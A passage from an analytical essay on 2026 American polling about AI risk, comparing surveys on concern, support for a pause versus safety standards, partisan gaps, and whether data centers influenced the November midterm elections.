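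Whether concern has grown over a longer period is less clear. Gallup's 2026 result only returned to its 2023 level, and Pew's measure of concern has hardly moved since August 2023. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive responses in each. The share of positive responses again seems to depend on the answer options. It was only 9% in Gallup's survey, which offers a middle answer, but 34% in Quinnipiac's, which does not.

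### Whether the September effect lasted

The strongest sign of a change in September is the jump David Shor found in how important voters considered AI. Together with Quinnipiac's flat result, this suggests the warnings made people think about AI more without making them expect more harm from it. Downs's work on attention gives reason to expect a later fall.

As of early December, no pollster seems to have published new answers to the September questions about extinction or the pace of development. The November exit polls covered data centers, and the Reagan Institute's November survey covered military AI. Roser's comparison came out on November 16, but its Pew figures match those from June.

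Chapman University's annual survey of American fears could also give the false impression that fear of AI rose in the autumn. It made news in November because AI had entered the top ten fears for the first time. But according to Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), a Greek report on the survey, the interviews took place between April 7 and 21, months before Coxon resigned. The survey had also never included questions specifically about AI before, so there is no earlier rank for comparison.

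### Fear without priority

The Chapman survey shows how fear differs from priority. Of its 1,221 respondents, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war, and just ahead of a loved one becoming seriously ill (51.8%). Few people would conclude that Americans care as much about AI in politics as about a sick child or parent, because the ranking counts how many people report a fear, not how much it matters to them.

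AI ranks far lower when people have to name what matters most. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports two polls from October. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, voters could name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, which tied for 19th, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. AI had ranked similarly low in the summer poll, where 6% of voters put it among their top two issues, so the September warnings did not turn it into a leading priority.

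As with the summer poll, such low figures don't mean that voters are indifferent. In a version of the *Times*/Siena poll for the most contested states, fewer than 1% named AI or data centers as their top issue, yet AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism. Fewer than 1% must also have named each of those, though most people would agree that Americans care about crime.

### Company leaders, the president and the parties

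In September, the president and the heads of the largest AI companies gave the public opposite advice about AI risk. If people adopt their party's views, Republicans should have become less worried after President Trump called the alarm a hoax. YouGov's September poll did find a partisan gap, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

But the parties already differed in March, when 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. The questions differ, so the gaps of 24 and 21 points aren't strictly comparable, but they don't clearly show that Trump's remarks divided the parties further. About half of Republicans also told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, even though the president opposed slowing it down.

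There is little reason to think executives persuaded the public either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Altman seems to have moved towards the public's view on a slowdown more than the reverse. In 2023, when most voters already wanted a slowdown, he was arguing that people in democracies should cheer on OpenAI's success. By September 2026 he supported a slowdown, and 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos it would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be bad.

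### Which remedies people choose

Even a large majority that wants slower development may not agree on a law. Support for stopping AI development varies enormously with the alternatives that people are offered:

| Poll | Choices | Pause, stop or ban | Leading alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause | Just under two-thirds | None offered |
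| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause or continue | 48% | Continue, 31% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, keep the current pace or go faster | 30% | Slow down, 47% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or required safety standards | 21% | Standards, 66% |

The survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, shows why questions about a single proposal are a poor guide. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. The two shares total well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both, and they may have meant only that they wanted more caution.

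The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the most useful evidence, because respondents had to choose between remedies. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. One option was a set of standards requiring companies to build in protections against the use of AI to make bioweapons and against AI evading human control. Another was a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe, which is close to what others call a pause.

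Comparing the two questions about a ban shows how many people see it as a fallback. Since 63% preferred a ban to no regulation but only 21% preferred it to safety standards, at least

$$63 - 21 = 42\%$$

of voters wanted a ban only if the alternative was no regulation at all. Required government review of the most capable models also beat voluntary review, by 65% to 22%.

The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it campaigns for regulation. Its *New Polling* (2026) presents a January survey alongside a call for AI legislation "now". The survey's questions may also have favored standards, because the standards option listed frightening dangers it would prevent, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users.

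The sample may also be a problem. The institute recruited from online panels that anyone can join, and 73% of respondents aged 65 or older were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. AP-NORC and Gallup found more negative views among young adults, and Quinnipiac's March poll showed little difference by age, so the institute's young respondents may not have been typical. Still, neither problem seems large enough to reverse the 45-point lead of standards over a ban.

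Quinnipiac's poll, from a university with no obvious stake in the outcome, had similar results. It found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given a choice of four speeds, 77% wanted to stop or slow down. Elbalad's *استطلاع*, an Arabic report on the poll, reports that 14% chose the current pace and 5% a faster one. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

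These results are mixed for MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt. A minority prefer a halt when they can choose something milder, though many more would accept one if they thought there was no other protection. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. That figure does not measure support for a halt, because at least 48% of voters must have both agreed with the statement and preferred standards to a ban. They probably saw proof of control as one of the standards a company should meet.

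Testing and safety standards are closer to what Trippenbach and colleagues want, and the polls suggest that people already support them without first worrying about jobs or children. Governments have adopted weaker measures. Shortly before Quinnipiac published its September poll, Trump agreed on voluntary safety measures with about twenty technology executives, according to Elbalad. The measures included independent evaluations of models but no binding federal rules.

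People may be less united when a safety law involves a trade-off. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% said safety should come before staying ahead in the innovation race, but 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, so at least half of Americans must hold both views. A politician who opposes a safety law could appeal to the second view, and none of these polls shows how many people would then change their minds.

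When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a ban and a local data center without AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the data center's AI systems would be subject to safety, security and transparency rules. Those rules would not make the building quieter or reduce its water use, so some of the opposition to data centers seems to be about AI. However, the rules also included retraining for workers, and any promise of regulation may have made the project sound more trustworthy.

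### What the midterm exit polls measured

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and some commentators gave AI part of the credit. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Other outlets soon described the combined 56% more broadly. Truthout (2026) describes it as the share who named "data centers and AI", and the subtitle of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says that data centers were "a top issue" for a majority.

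That is not what the 56% figure shows. Voters rated the importance of an issue that the pollster had already named, and nothing prevented them from giving several other issues the same rating. Here is an invented example. Suppose that voters rate ten issues and, on average, call 5.6 of them major or crucial. The average issue then scores

$$\frac{5.6}{10} = 56\%$$

and a score of 56% would make data centers an entirely ordinary issue. To interpret NBC's figure, one would need the ratings of other issues that voters judged on the same scale. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy topped voters' concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also says that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue". The networks have often shared an exit poll, so this may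 not be separate evidence.

Naming an issue can inflate its stated importance in other ways too. The question brings data centers to mind, and Zaller and Feldman argued that people answer from whatever reasons they have just thought of. Someone who dislikes data centers may call them a major factor just to express that dislike. Exit polls also ask people to explain a choice they have already made. A lifelong Democrat who voted for the Democratic candidate could sincerely mention data centers, even though that vote was never in doubt.

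NBC's 56% and the fewer than 0.5% in the *Times*/Siena poll therefore differ mostly because the questions were different. The lower figure better indicates how many people put AI or data centers first, but it leaves out everyone for whom they were a second or third reason. Neither figure measures how many people would have voted differently if data centers had not been an issue.

### Whether AI decided any races

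Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Democrats won by such wide margins that it is hard to credit any single issue. CBS News reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives the issue more weight and thinks opposition to data centers helped shape key races. The best evidence for this view is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among opponents of data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican.

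Much of that gap would exist even if data centers had changed no votes, because 76% of Democrats opposed local data centers, compared with 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. If each group made up a third of the population, Democrats would be 39% of all opponents and Republicans 27%. The researchers found that opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But people who were unusually angry with Trump might have turned against both his party and the data centers he promoted. The survey also recorded only people's intentions in August.

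A small number of voters could still have mattered in a close race. If 1% of voters switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin changes by 2 points, because one side loses a point and the other gains one. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political committees that supports AI safety, argues that campaigns win by combining small groups of intense voters. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare AI with abortion and gun safety, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but can swing elections. Nobody has yet measured how many voters AI could sway in this way.

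Campaigns acted as if AI mattered to voters. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its messaging for almost half of the key contested races, and technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects of Democratic ad spending. Most of the campaign messages that Hashim and colleagues describe concerned data centers, tax breaks or links to technology companies, but one in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Strategists can misjudge voters, so campaign spending is only indirect evidence of what influenced voters.

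Politicians also changed course before anyone voted. Texas governor Greg Abbott had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to halt data center construction and dismissed his pause as one "in name only".
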